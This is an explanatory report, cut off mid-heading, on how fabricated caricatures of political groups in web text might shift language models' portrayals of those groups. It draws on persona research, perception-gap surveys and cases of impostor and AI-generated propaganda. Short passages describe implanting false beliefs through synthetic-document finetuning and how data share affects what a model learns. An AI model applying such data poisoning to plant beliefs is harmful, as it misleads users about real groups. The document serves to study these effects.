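# How synthetic caricatures of political groups in web data distort model representations

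## Caricatures, web text and a model's picture of a group

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of what they express about the world from text that developers collect from the web. Much of that text is about political groups, meaning parties, movements and their voters. Members write some of it, and journalists, pollsters, opponents, people pretending to be members and, increasingly, software write more. This text influences the answers people get when they ask a chatbot what a party's supporters want, or when a researcher has a model answer a survey in the supporters' place. Whether fabricated and exaggerated text carries over into those answers depends on what is online, what developers train on and how training works.

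### What counts as a caricature

A caricature exaggerates a group's distinctive traits or views beyond what its members hold. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) takes two criteria from a 1975 account by Perkins. A caricature exaggerates, and it also individuates, meaning that it stays faithful to whatever sets the subject apart. A complete distortion is therefore not a caricature. Suppose most members of a party want higher fuel taxes, and one in ten wants to ban private cars. A post in which the whole party demands a ban is a caricature, while a post claiming that the party wants to abolish schools is just false. A stereotype is a generalization about a category of people, whereas a caricature is a particular depiction, which may or may not draw on a stereotype.

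A synthetic caricature of a political group is one that software, or a person posing as a member, has fabricated. It can look much like sincere hostile opinion or satire. An opponent who writes that the party "wants your car" may be exaggerating wildly but sincerely, and the claim tells readers something about what opponents think. A satirist also exaggerates, but expects the audience to see the joke. An impersonator writes "we in the party won't rest until the last car is scrap" and hopes readers will believe a member wrote it. Software can produce any of these on request. It can also produce text that isn't caricature, such as an accurate summary of the party's poll numbers, so knowing that a machine wrote a text does little to show which kind it is.

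These distinctions depend on who wrote a text and why, but text copied from a web page often lacks that information. Satire is also difficult to handle because it mixes invention with fact. *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (2026) describes a test in which models had to name the real target of satirical news stories. When the researchers labeled individual sentences as exaggerated, the models scored lower at naming the target in 14 of 16 comparisons, apparently because the label discouraged them from using real events mentioned in those sentences. A developer who discards exaggerated text would also lose some true information.

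### How text becomes a portrayal

A model's portrayal of a group is the set of beliefs it attributes to the group, directly or by implication, in estimates, descriptions or role-play. Training produces these portrayals in two stages.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model processes web-scale text and predicts each next token, which is a word or piece of a word. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. It doesn't check whether a sentence is true or its author is honest. If many passages continue "members of the party want to" with "ban cars", the model becomes more likely to predict that continuation, regardless of who wrote the passages.

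Post-training turns the resulting text predictor into an assistant, using example conversations and ratings of its answers. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, since predicting a speech or a forum thread requires some model of the speaker. Post-training, in their account, then refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which users normally talk to. They are unsure how complete the account is. If it is roughly right, a caricature could distort either what the Assistant reports about party members or the party-member character that the model produces when a user asks for one.

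### Text about a group and text by its members

A careful reader of the web gives more weight to what a party's members say about it than to what its opponents say. A model could in principle do something similar, because text contains clues about who wrote it. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, built a toy encyclopedia to show this. One type of author believed one set of propositions, another type believed a different set, and a third believed everything, including contradictory propositions. Each of the 10,000 documents had a single author, and none named its author's type. After a model was trained to predict the next word in these documents, a simple classifier could identify the author type with 98% accuracy from the model's internal state halfway through a new document. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) extends the idea to real text,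 hypothesizing that models group authors who share beliefs and writing styles.

Impersonation makes this kind of inference harder. An impostor copies the group's vocabulary and grievances, and changes only how extreme the position is. A model might then learn a separate type of author, such as "troll pretending to be a member", or it might broaden its picture of members to include the impostors. Andreas's encyclopedia contained no impostors, so it doesn't show which of these would happen.

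Web text is hard to label by group even without impostors. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) point out in *Large language models that replace human participants* that it rarely comes with its author's identity attached. A woman writing about immigration seldom begins by saying that she is a woman. When a passage does name an identity, an outsider may well have written it. The researchers asked 3,200 people either to answer questions as themselves or to imitate someone from another group, then compared both sets of answers with those of four models told to adopt the same identities. For some groups, the models' answers were closer to the imitations than to what group members said themselves. On questions about the experience of having a given identity, this was true for people with impaired vision in 18 of 24 combinations of model and measure, and for non-binary people in 16. Results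 varied considerably by group and type of question. None of the 16 identities was a political party, and the models date from 2023. Parties still seem likely to have the same problem, because opponents talk about them constantly and many supporters never mention their affiliation when they write about schools or rent.

Wang and colleagues also argue that next-token training encourages flattening, or showing a group as more uniform than it is. The training objective rewards the more likely answer and does little to make a model reproduce the range of answers members would give, so flattening can happen even when the data contains no caricatures.

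### Three senses in which a model "believes" something

Andreas doubts that a model trained on authors who disagree has beliefs as a whole, and instead attributes beliefs to the authors it simulates. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), however, reports that highly capable models behave coherently enough in single-shot decisions that we can predict what they do by attributing beliefs to them. For political groups, it helps to distinguish how a model describes the group when asked, how it acts when told to be a member, and what its internal activations encode.

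A model can give a very different picture of a group when it describes the group's opinions than when it answers as a member. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, had models predict how people in 66 countries and regions answered the World Values Survey. One method asked the model to write out a percentage for each answer. The other used a persona prompt, which told the model to answer as a typical member of the group, and read off the probability of each option. For 37% of the questions, averaged over three models, the two methods gave different most likely answers. On an entropy measure, where higher means more varied, the human answers scored 0.77, the written percentages 0.83 to 0.87, and the persona answers 0.17 to 0.51. So the same model can describe a country as slightly more divided than it is, yet answer as if its people nearly all agreed. *BehaviorBench* (2026) shows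 a similar pattern on a wider set of behavioral-science tasks, with most general-purpose models describing a population's answers more accurately than they simulated them.

Activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, are harder to interpret. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) gave the model Llama 3.1 8B some 190,000 tweets by members of the US Congress. When asked for the author's party, the model was right 64.4% of the time. Given one tweet from each party, a probe (a simple classifier fitted to the activations) would rank them correctly about 94.5% of the time. Tam warns that the two figures measure different things, partly because many tweets contain no partisan signal. A model that recognizes how politicians write does not necessarily have an estimate of what voters believe.

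A model's activations also don't hold one fixed picture of a group. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) measured whether words that lean toward "liberal" inside the same Llama model also lean toward "good". With no instructions, the correlation was 0.02. It was 0.75 when the model was told to respond as a liberal Democrat, but when told to respond as a conservative Republican, the model linked "conservative" to "good" instead (0.79). Across eight models, the differences between the two personas resembled those between simple word models trained separately on liberal and conservative text, with an average correlation of 0.64. This is some evidence that the personas draw on patterns found in partisan writing, although it doesn't show whether that writing was sincere.

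A model can also play a role without much change in what it represents as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained models on answers written in the voice of historical figures. The larger model took on the assigned identity in 98% of checks, but false claims from the figure's era moved by only 0.05 on an internal scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. So if a model caricatures a party member when playing one, that is weak evidence that it would also give a caricatured estimate.

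### What a 5% share could do

Go back to the invented party, 10% of whose members want to ban cars. Suppose that the training data contain 1,000 passages indicating what members think about a ban. Of these, 950 mirror the membership, so 95 of them favor it. The other 50 are caricatures, and every one favors it. A model that learned the plain average would put support at 145 in 1,000, or 14.5%. The distance from the truth, 4.5 points, has the same form as what survey researchers call a perception gap: the share of a group that others think holds a view, minus the share that does. In general,

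shift = s × (c − m),

where s is the caricatures' share of the passages, c the level of support they show and m the true level. Under plain averaging, then, a 5% share can never move an estimate by more than five points.

The 5% share counts all passages, whether or not they name the party. A caricature has to name its target, but ordinary members often don't say which party they support. If only one in five of the 950 ordinary passages mentions the party, there are 190 labeled ordinary passages and 50 caricatures. Caricatures then make up 21% of the labeled text, and the average rises to about 29%. If instead all the passages are counted, but each caricature appears five times and each ordinary passage once, caricatures also make up 21%. Filtering out four in five caricatures from the original thousand passages would lower the average to 10.9%.

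Real training does not compute averages, however, and learning can have thresholds. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text. A model with 410 million parameters memorized almost none of the biographies when they made up 30% of the mixture, but about 80% of them when they made up 40%. The researchers attribute this to the model's limited capacity, which it allocates where it most reduces prediction error. It can therefore suddenly start learning a small dataset as that dataset's share grows. The percentages shouldn't transfer to caricature, because over a million separate biographies need far more capacity than one claim about a party. The study also found that restating the facts compactly and showing each one more often restored learning at low shares. Caricature seems closer to these conditions,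 since it repeats a few claims many times.

Work on synthetic-document finetuning, further training on generated documents that all assume some claim is true, points to smaller amounts. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) found that false claims typically took hold in a 70-billion-parameter model after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Claims that the model already found plausible were easier to implant. This is relevant to caricatures, which exaggerate real differences. However, the documents in those experiments all agreed with one another, while a caricature on the web competes with text that contradicts it.

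Evidence is mixed on whether it matters where a text appears. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite famous institutions, fictional ones or none, and saw no difference in how well models absorbed the claims. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that attaching web addresses to pretraining documents made learning more efficient, and suggests that models may learn to favor useful sources, or merely to group documents by source. Either would help a model keep a satire site's text separate from other text. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that 13 models preferred claims from governments and newspapers to claims from social media, but lost this preference when the less credible source's claim was repeated. However, that experiment put the competing claims in the prompt and did not train the models on them.

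The form of the text also affects how strongly a model learns from it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained models on short reactions expressing one belief about the self, such as being incapable. In one model, choices on untrained questions shifted toward that belief by 22.0 percentage points when the sentences were the model's own replies, by 16.5 when they were another person's thoughts, and by 11.2 when they were worksheet examples. Mixing in replies expressing a second belief weakened the effect. By analogy, sincere text from members should dilute caricature, and the same fabricated sentence may distort a model's picture of a group more in a chat dataset than in a scraped article. Post-training can also change an assistant's answers about a party while leaving its portrayal of a party member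 much as pretraining made it.

### Four links and the rival explanations

For synthetic caricature to distort the models that people use, four things must hold:

1. The content exists online in quantity.
2. It gets through collection and filtering into training data.
3. Training on it shifts a model's picture of the group.
4. Deployed models err in the direction that the caricatures point.

No known study follows the same content through all four links. The last link is the easiest to test, but its results are also the easiest to misread because other causes produce the same errors. Isolating the effect would take two otherwise identical models, one trained with the caricatures and one without.

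The most obvious rival explanation is sincere human misperception. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) notes that people tend to underestimate how far they agree with the other party, and they write what they believe. A model may also exaggerate real differences between parties on its own, beyond what accurate text would justify. Post-training may tilt portrayals too. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) cites evaluations in which models tuned on human feedback best matched liberal, well-educated, high-income respondents. But post-training can hardly explain everything, since *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) shows that models predict some parties' own texts worse than others' both before and after instruction tuning. Finally, the test itself may produce the distortion. In *From Caricature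 to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) deleted a few explicitly partisan lines from the persona prompts in a simulated social network, and the network went from near-total segregation by party to cross-party ties approaching those on real Twitter.

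## Surveys of how people misjudge their political opponents

People often sincerely misjudge their political opponents, and psychologists have been measuring this error since at least the 1990s. Yudkin, Hawkins and Dixon (2019), in *The Perception Gap*, cite a 1995 study in which campaigners for and against legal abortion both overestimated how far apart they were. They measured the error issue by issue in their own survey for More in Common, an organization that works against polarization.

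### The 2019 survey

The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,100 American adults between November 7 and 10, 2018, just after the midterm elections. The sample included 936 Democrats, 755 Republicans and 409 Independents. Members of each party said whether they agreed with a different set of seven statements. They then guessed what percentage of the other party's voters agreed with the statements given to that party. Independents only guessed, and did so for both parties.

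The researchers called a view extreme if people on the other side would see it that way. In an earlier survey, 95% of Democrats had said that racism was at least a somewhat serious problem, so a Republican who denied that racism still exists counted as holding an extreme view. The justification is looser for some statements. For example, the researchers classed as extreme the view that it isn't important to protect men from false accusations of sexual assault. Their evidence that Republicans would agree is that 78% of them think people are too sensitive about sex and gender, which is a different question.

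On average, Democrats and Republicans thought 55% of their opponents held the extreme view, but about 30% did. The table gives six of the 14 views, with figures converted where necessary to show the share who held the extreme view.

| Extreme view | Group | Share holding it | Opponents' average guess | Perception gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most police are bad people | Democrats | 15% | 52% | 37 |
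| The US should have completely open borders | Democrats | 29% | 62% | 33 |
| The US should abolish ICE, the immigration enforcement agency | Democrats | 47% | 60% | 13 |
| Properly controlled immigration can't be good for America | Republicans | 15% | 48% | 33 |
| Racism no longer exists in America | Republicans | 21% | 49% | 28 |
| People are wrong to be concerned about climate change | Republicans | 54% | 56% | 2 |

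These figures can't show which party understands the other better. Republicans counted as extreme only if they rejected a mild statement, but on four of the seven Democratic items, Democrats had to endorse a radical one. More in Common acknowledges that other statements would probably have produced gaps of a different size. The climate item measured concern rather than support for any policy, so it doesn't show whether Democrats would guess Republican support for a policy such as a carbon tax equally well.

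People who kept up with public affairs most of the time misjudged their opponents the most. Their estimates were off by 28 points on average, compared with 10 points for people who kept up only now and then. After adjusting for income, education, age, gender, ideology and partisanship, Yudkin and colleagues found that errors were 11 points larger among users of Breitbart News and 8 points larger among readers of sites such as Slate and the Huffington Post. Errors were 6 points smaller among viewers of the broadcast networks ABC, CBS and NBC.

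Among Democrats, the gap was wider among those with more education, rising from 9 points for those who hadn't finished high school to 34 for those with a postgraduate degree. The 9-point figure comes from only about 28 people (3% of 936 Democrats). The correlation between education and the gap was weak for Democrats, at 0.19, and close to zero for Republicans. Educated Democrats were also more likely to have friends who shared their politics, which the researchers suggest is part of the reason. All of these links are correlations. News may mislead people, or people who already think badly of the other party may follow more news.

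### History, democracy and violence

More in Common has since found wide gaps on other subjects. Oshinski's *What We Get Wrong About Each Other* reports that in a 2022 survey, 93% of Republicans agreed that Americans have a responsibility to learn from their past, while Democrats guessed 35%. Among Democrats, 92% wanted all students to learn how the Declaration of Independence and the Constitution advanced freedom and equality, while Republicans guessed 45%. People also misjudge how much politics means to others. Only 4% of Evangelicals called their party their most important identity, but non-Evangelicals guessed 41%. Oshinski gives no figures on violence but warns that people who overestimate the other side's support for extreme actions may become more open to such actions themselves.

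Polarization Research Lab's *Misinformation on Support for Political Violence* (2023) found that Democrats thought 46.2% of Republicans supported political violence, when 0.7% did. Republicans thought 43.1% of Democrats did, when 1.8% did. For violations of democratic norms, the overestimates reached 48.7 points. *Democrats overestimate Republicans' support for political violence more than vice versa* found smaller errors. In its first study, Democrats guessed 29.6% against an actual 1.83%, and Republicans guessed 19.48% against 3.54%. The difference between the parties held up in a larger, nationally representative sample, but it didn't extend to guesses about non-political crime.

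Partisans also doubt each other's commitment to democracy and basic morality. In Beyond Conflict's *Misperceptions about support for democratic norms*, Democrats thought the average Democrat valued democratic characteristics more than the average Republican did, by 56% in one study and 77% in another. Republicans favored their own side by 82% and 88%. Neuroscience News' *Overestimation of Opponents' Immorality Fuels Political Divide* reports that members of both parties overestimate how many of their opponents approve of obvious wrongs such as theft and animal abuse. It also reports signs of the same bias in social media posts, a kind of text that a model might learn from.

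The surveys above are all American, but *Exploring motivated reasoning in polarization over the unfolding 2023 judicial reform in Israel* asked Israelis how many of their compatriots supported and opposed the government's plan to change the courts. Supporters thought that 51% of people backed it, and opponents thought that 54% opposed it, so each camp saw itself as the majority. This is an error about the number of opponents, and it doesn't show whether Israelis also exaggerate what those opponents believe.

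### Guesses that drift towards the middle

Some of the gap may have nothing to do with politics. YouGov found that Americans put the share of left-handed adults at 34%, when it is 10 to 12%, and nobody campaigns against left-handers. Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025), in *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, attribute such errors to uncertainty. The idea, which Landy, Guay and Marghetis put forward in 2017, is that people who are unsure of a proportion combine their impression of it with a general expectation about proportions. *The psychophysics of society* calls this a sensible way to act under uncertainty. In simplified form,

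guess = w × impression + (1 − w) × expectation,

where w is the weight a person gives to the impression. Someone who has the impression that 2% of opponents support violence, expects 50% and weights the two equally will answer 26%. That is not far from the 29.6% that Democrats guessed in one of the violence studies.

The 2019 survey fits this account rather well. Gaps were widest where the true figure was far from 50%, as with police and controlled immigration, and almost vanished where it was close to 50%, as with climate concern. So Democrats may not understand Republicans any better on climate than on racism. Independents' average guesses for the 14 extreme views all fell between 35% and 55%, while the true figures ran from 15% to 54%. Opponents overestimated extreme views by 19 points for Republicans and 27 for Democrats, while a person who answered 50% every time would have overestimated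 them by about 16 and 21.

A pull towards 50% can't explain guesses that cross 50%, however. On nine of the 14 views, opponents on average mistook a minority for a majority, though in some cases only just. Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, use the same logic against Guay and colleagues. In their experiments, people who saw sets of faces that were 45% Black estimated the share at above 50%. When the minority made up 25% of a set, people overestimated it more if it was Black than if it was White, which a general rule about proportions would not predict. Kardosh and Sklar conclude that minorities stand out in perception and memory, but accept that uncertainty probably contributes too. Their exchange with Guay and colleagues is about the size of groups, so applying it to opponents' opinions is an inference.

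More in Common's own reply is that if people were simply bad with numbers, the least educated should guess worst. Yet the "Politically Disengaged", the least educated of its seven segments of Americans, missed by only 10 points. The breakdown by party and education weakens this argument, because Republicans without a high school diploma had the widest gap of all, at 35 points.

### Right about the average, wrong about the spread

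Dias, Lelkes and Pearl (2024), in *American partisans vastly under-estimate the diversity of other partisans' policy attitudes*, question whether people exaggerate their opponents' views. They gave participants 20 tokens, each standing for one member of a party, to place along an 11-point scale of opinion on abortion, border control or gun control. In a sample of 2,069 people matched to the US population, partisans underestimated the spread of opinion in the other party by more than a factor of two, and did much the same for their own. But Democrats placed the average Republican within 0.07 points of the actual average, and Republicans placed the average Democrat within 0.02.

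The form of the question explains some of the conflict with earlier research. In another study by Dias and colleagues, participants who had to name a single position for each party put the average Democrat and Republican 5.7 to 6.4 points apart, depending on the issue. Those who placed tokens put them 4.8 to 5.2 points apart, which still exaggerated the true distance of 3.0 to 3.7 points. This sample came from online panels, not a representative survey. Participants also tended to place tokens at extreme positions first. Dias and colleagues suggest that extreme members of a party come to mind most easily and dominate quick answers.

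People who underestimate how much opinion varies within a party can show a perception gap even if they get the average right. Suppose a party's members average 6.5 on a 0-to-10 scale, with a standard deviation of 3. Observers get the average right but think the standard deviation is 1.4. If opinion follows a bell curve, 69% of members lie above the midpoint, but the observers will say 86%. They will guess too low for more extreme positions, saying that 14% of members lie above 8 when 31% do. Of the 14 extreme views in the 2019 survey, 12 were minority views. Observers who only underestimated the spread should generally have guessed too low on those 12, but real opponents guessed too high on all of them. Flattening, the underestimate of spread that Dias and colleagues found, therefore seems to be an additional error that does not account for the one More in Common measured.

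### Loose questions and insincere answers

Researchers measure a perception gap by comparing two sets of survey answers, either of which can be wrong. UC Santa Barbara's *A Threat Reconsidered* describes a paper co-written by the political scientist Clayton Nall, which argues that flawed questions and disengaged respondents have inflated poll figures on the acceptability of political violence. Suppose four of the five possible answers to a question count as some degree of support. A respondent who clicks at random will then be counted as a supporter four times out of five. If one respondent in ten does this, the poll will show about 8% support even if nobody supports political violence.

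Such inflation makes the perception gap look smaller than it is. Vague wording can also make the gap look larger, if people guessing their opponents' views imagine a shove at a rally while the opponents, answering for themselves, imagine a murder. The very wide gaps measured on violence are therefore reliable only if both groups had the same acts in mind.

People may also exaggerate on purpose to make the other party look bad. Dias and colleagues tested this by offering some participants money for accurate answers. Paying them didn't change the spread of the distributions they drew, but in some cases it made the averages less extreme, so a little of the exaggeration is probably a deliberate show of support for their own side. Whether the exaggeration is sincere matters less for training data than for psychology, because partisans who exaggerate on purpose in an anonymous survey presumably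 do so online as well.

### Why the gap arises

The University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026) reports that 10% of users produce over 90% of political content online. The funhouse mirror in the title comes from New York University researchers, including the psychologist Jay Van Bavel, who compared social media to a funhouse mirror that a vocal minority distorts (Yang, Young and Vela, *How a small but vocal minority of social media users distort reality*). Oshinski quotes a New York University estimate that less than 3% of tweets represent the political opinions of about 90% of the population.

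In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) show how a small, very active minority misleads readers. Their participants thought that about 41% of Reddit accounts had posted a severely toxic comment, meaning one that software predicted nine in ten people would find hateful, aggressive or disrespectful. The true share was 3.1%. These accounts wrote a third of everything on the platform, toxic or not. Participants in the first study came close to that figure, guessing 38%, but attributed this content to far too many people. The error was smaller with a lower cut-off. When the researchers counted any comment that half of people were predicted to find toxic, 33% of accounts qualified and the overestimate fell to 8 percentage points.

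Whether the busiest posters are also the most hostile seems to vary by site. *Disproportionate Voices* (2025) found that the most active 1% of news commenters were more likely to post hateful comments than the next 9%, and that the gap between busy and quiet commenters was particularly wide on politics. *Grievance Politics vs. Policy Debates* (2026) found no strong positive correlation on Truth Social or Reddit between how much people posted and how toxic their posts were. Readers may also mistake hostility for an extreme opinion. Brady asked Twitter users how outraged they had felt while writing, and found that readers inferred more outrage than the writers reported. In follow-up experiments, this misreading led people to see groups as more ideologically extreme.

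People who post about politics may also understand their opponents less well. More in Common's *The Perception Gap*, a web summary of the 2019 study, reports that the 26% of Americans who share political posts had an average gap of 29 points, against 18 for everyone else. But *Why partisans feel hated*, a study that followed people through the 2020 election, did not find this pattern when it asked them how much the other party hated theirs. According to the summary in *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective*, people who posted a lot were no more wrong than others, and those who began posting more became more accurate.

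### Showing people the survey figures

Several researchers have tried to correct these misperceptions by telling people what the other side thinks. In *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans' support for partisan violence*, Mernyk, Pink and colleagues (2022) found the effect the title describes. In *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support*, Druckman (2023) found no effect when participants also received competing information. Voelkel and colleagues (2024) ran a large comparison of treatments, including several corrections, and found that many reduced partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes.

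The most sceptical paper, *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective* (2024), pools 67 statistical tests from 12 studies and finds weak evidence that corrections work. It then reports experiments with 2,846 people that changed what participants believed about the other party's demographics, policy views and support for undemocratic practices. These changes had no consistent effect on animosity or support for violence.

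Most of this dispute is about whether people become less hostile once they know the figures. The experiments did change what participants believed about the other party, which matters more for the accuracy of portrayals. Plain survey figures can evidently correct people's estimates even when their feelings don't change.

### What a model could learn from sincere writing

Next-token training weights text by its volume, not by how many people wrote it. A model trained on a third of Reddit's text without tracking its authors could easily overestimate, as Lee's participants did, how much of the public a few prolific accounts represent. People who post about politics may also judge their opponents less accurately than their readers do. More in Common's figures imply an average gap of about 21 points for all adults, eight points lower than among those who share political posts.

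Sincere text could distort a model's estimate of a group's views even without fabricated passages. Republicans thought 62% of Democrats favored open borders, when 29% did. Suppose that Republicans write half of the passages about what Democrats want at the border, based on that guess, and Democrats write the other half, based on the true figure. A model that learned the plain average would put support at 45.5%, which is 16.5 points too high. If all the sincere text were accurate, caricatures in which every Democrat demands open borders would have to make up 23% of the passages to cause the same error.

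Real posts could reflect more or less of the gap than this. A Republican who thinks 62% of Democrats want open borders will usually just write that Democrats want open borders, which pushes the average up further. But if part of the gap arises only when people turn an impression into a number, as Guay and colleagues argue, that part would not appear in their posts. A model might still show it by hedging towards the middle when asked for a percentage.

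A model that overstates Democratic support for open borders, or makes all Republicans sound alike, could therefore have learned to do so from what ordinary partisans write. Human guesses are a useful benchmark for this reason when researchers compare a model's estimates with survey answers. An exaggerated portrayal in a conversation with a model is little evidence of where the exaggeration came from. Errors much larger than those people make would be harder to attribute to sincere partisans, although the model might have added the excess itself. The clearest sign of synthetic caricature would be a model error on a subject that people generally judge well, if fabricated posts were wrong in the same direction.

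## Studies of fabricated and inflammatory political content online

Journalists and researchers have documented a lot of fabricated political content, but little of it is synthetic caricature. Most of the cases from 2026 either flatter the group they imitate or attack particular politicians, with little about voters.

### Impostors who make a group look worse

In June 2014, users of the anonymous message board 4chan posed as feminists on Twitter and demanded an end to Father's Day. Slate's *The black feminists behind #YourSlipIsShowing, a campaign against Twitter trolls* (2019) quotes a tweet promising to restore the day "when men stop raping and killing us". The hoaxers and people responding to them used the campaign's hashtags more than 40,000 times in a day, according to The Daily Dot (2014). One person who apparently believed the hoax wrote that this was why no one could take modern feminists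 seriously.

The hoax was part of a longer campaign called Operation Lollipop, whose participants came largely from men's rights and pick-up artist communities. BuzzFeed News' *Activists Are Outing Hundreds Of Twitter Users Believed To Be 4chan Trolls* reports that they posed as women of color to embarrass online activists, who responded by listing over 200 suspected impostors. The Father's Day tweets are a clear case of synthetic caricature because they combined a concern many feminists share, violence by men, with a demand that no real movement was making.

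The hoax continued to spread after it was exposed. According to HuffPost, Tucker Carlson acknowledged on *Fox and Friends* that the hashtag "started as a joke" but said it was catching on with feminists. A guest, Susan Patton, added that the people behind it wanted to end men. In 2016, a photograph of two women holding anti-Father's Day signs circulated as evidence of the movement, but Snopes found that someone had altered the signs. A caricature can therefore lead people to write sincere text that repeats it, and nothing about those writers would reveal that the text originated in a hoax.

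Media Manipulation Casebook's *Butterfly Attack* describes a three-year campaign in which pranksters and right-wing extremists posed as Black Twitter users and took over the hashtag #Blaxit, partly to reduce Democratic turnout. The Outline's *Black feminists on Twitter prove yet again we need to listen* notes that Russia's Internet Research Agency used similar tactics for the 2016 election. Some of its accounts impersonated Black Lives Matter activists, and Twitter suspended 3,814 accounts linked to the agency, according to Hybrid Mag. Those accounts did not necessarily all post caricatures, since an impostor who wants followers may simply repeat what real activists say without exaggerating it.

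A recent example concerns people who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, whom critics call "doomers". Obsolete reports that two writers, Lorenz and Johnston, connected a nonprofit named Build American AI to two X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people with this fear, while "John Doomer" posed as one of them. John Doomer answered one warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". According to *The Influence Machine*, the nonprofit's money comes from a super PAC funded by AI executives and investors.

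AI-generated news articles may be caricaturing critics of the AI industry. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* describes The Wire by Acutus, a site that publishes AI-generated articles attacking these critics. The site also emailed critics for comment under the name of a reporter who doesn't exist. PauseAI, a campaign group that received one of these emails, says in *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* that the planned article was about "escalating anti-AI radicalism". If the site exaggerates how radical its targets are, its articles are synthetic caricatures in ordinary web text, the form that crawlers collect most easily. Showing that it exaggerates would take a survey of what the critics believe.

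### Imitations that flatter or reinforce a group

The New York Times began tracking AI-generated Trump supporters on TikTok in January 2026 and found at least 304 accounts, according to *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media*, The Star's reprint of the investigation. Researchers at Purdue University found another dozen across three platforms, and an analyst at the company Alethea found nine on YouTube. Repetition made the accounts recognizable as fake. A blonde at a racetrack, a brunette at a stadium and a redhead at a basketball court all spoke the same sentence, with the same ungrammatical caption. One avatar changed appearance six times in 37 videos, and another had a heavy foreign accent in two posts and an American one the next day.

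These avatars are good-looking and friendly, so they hardly discredit the people they imitate. They could still distort a model's picture of Trump supporters by flattening it, because hundreds of supposed members express the same few sentiments in the same words. Some avatars also talk about the "radical left", and those posts might caricature the left. The Times and the researchers it consulted found no similar left-leaning network.

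Impostors can also try to strengthen a cause. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network, probably based in China, that used ChatGPT to write posts against US data centers in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. Such reports make it easier to dismiss sincere opponents as fakes, a concern in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026). Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a Utah data center, said he had "irrefutable" evidence that protest organizers were proxies for the Chinese government, but later said he had none. Anyone counting synthetic caricatures could make the same mistake by treating extreme content alone as proof that a post is fake, which would remove a group's real radicals from the record.

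### Attacks on politicians and invented news

In 2026, a network of around a dozen YouTube channels showed apparently ordinary people talking about the failures of Democratic politicians. Tani (2026), in *Paid actors, AI writing*, found that at least some of them were actors reading scripts apparently written with or by a language model. The company Riddance AI had noticed that the channels resembled each other. Tani links the network to Virelox, whose founder says it is an independent publisher that takes no money from campaigns. Ten of the channels used the same music as another channel belonging to the founder, and seven used the phrase "here's the part that should stop you cold". One of the actors said that his videos expressed his own political opinions, so even a paid performance may be partly sincere.

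The scripts mostly attacked named mayors, governors and members of Congress. A viewer might infer something about Democrats in general, but a video about New York's mayor panicking doesn't describe what Democratic voters want. Neither do most of the fabricated clips that appeared before the November midterms. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report on AI-made clips of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher attacking Democrats. US intelligence attributes the celebrity clips to Russia, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026). MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) reports that other videos used the names and photographs of private individuals to malign two Democratic Senate candidates.

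Some of the celebrity clips promoted the hashtag #AllDemocratsAreCriminals. The hashtag refers to a whole group but doesn't exaggerate any position Democrats hold, so it is closer to a plain falsehood than to a caricature. Training on it might make a model's output more hostile to Democrats without changing the model's estimate of how many want open borders.

The Canadian case is even further from caricature. Steel (2026), in *Stolen Faces*, identified 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts by their matching formats, captions and typing errors. The operators took videos of real influencers and redrew their mouths to fit new scripts, most of them about Canada and its trade war with the United States. In one case, the hair and eyes correlated with the original footage at 0.90 and 0.84, but the mouth at only 0.61. TikTok's own label appeared on only 4% of the videos built on real creators' footage.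 The scripts had no consistent political line. The operators made one influencer appear to say both that Canada's economy was collapsing and that the country was building a future beyond the United States.

Text propaganda is more directly relevant to training data. Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, collected 2,646 French articles from 84 websites that investigators had tied to a pro-Russian operation. On 50 of the sites, they found fragments of instructions to a language model. One article still contained the model's full checklist of instructions it had followed, which included condemning President Macron and Ukraine's leadership and speaking well of Putin. Exaggeration was common. One article accused Macron's government of worsening an economic crisis by ignoring thefts of expensive bicycles. But the instructions targeted leaders, and the checklist did not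 include misrepresenting a party's voters. Data filters may or may not remove such articles, or those from the pro-Russian Pravda network.

### Political memes, and the missing caricatures of conservatives

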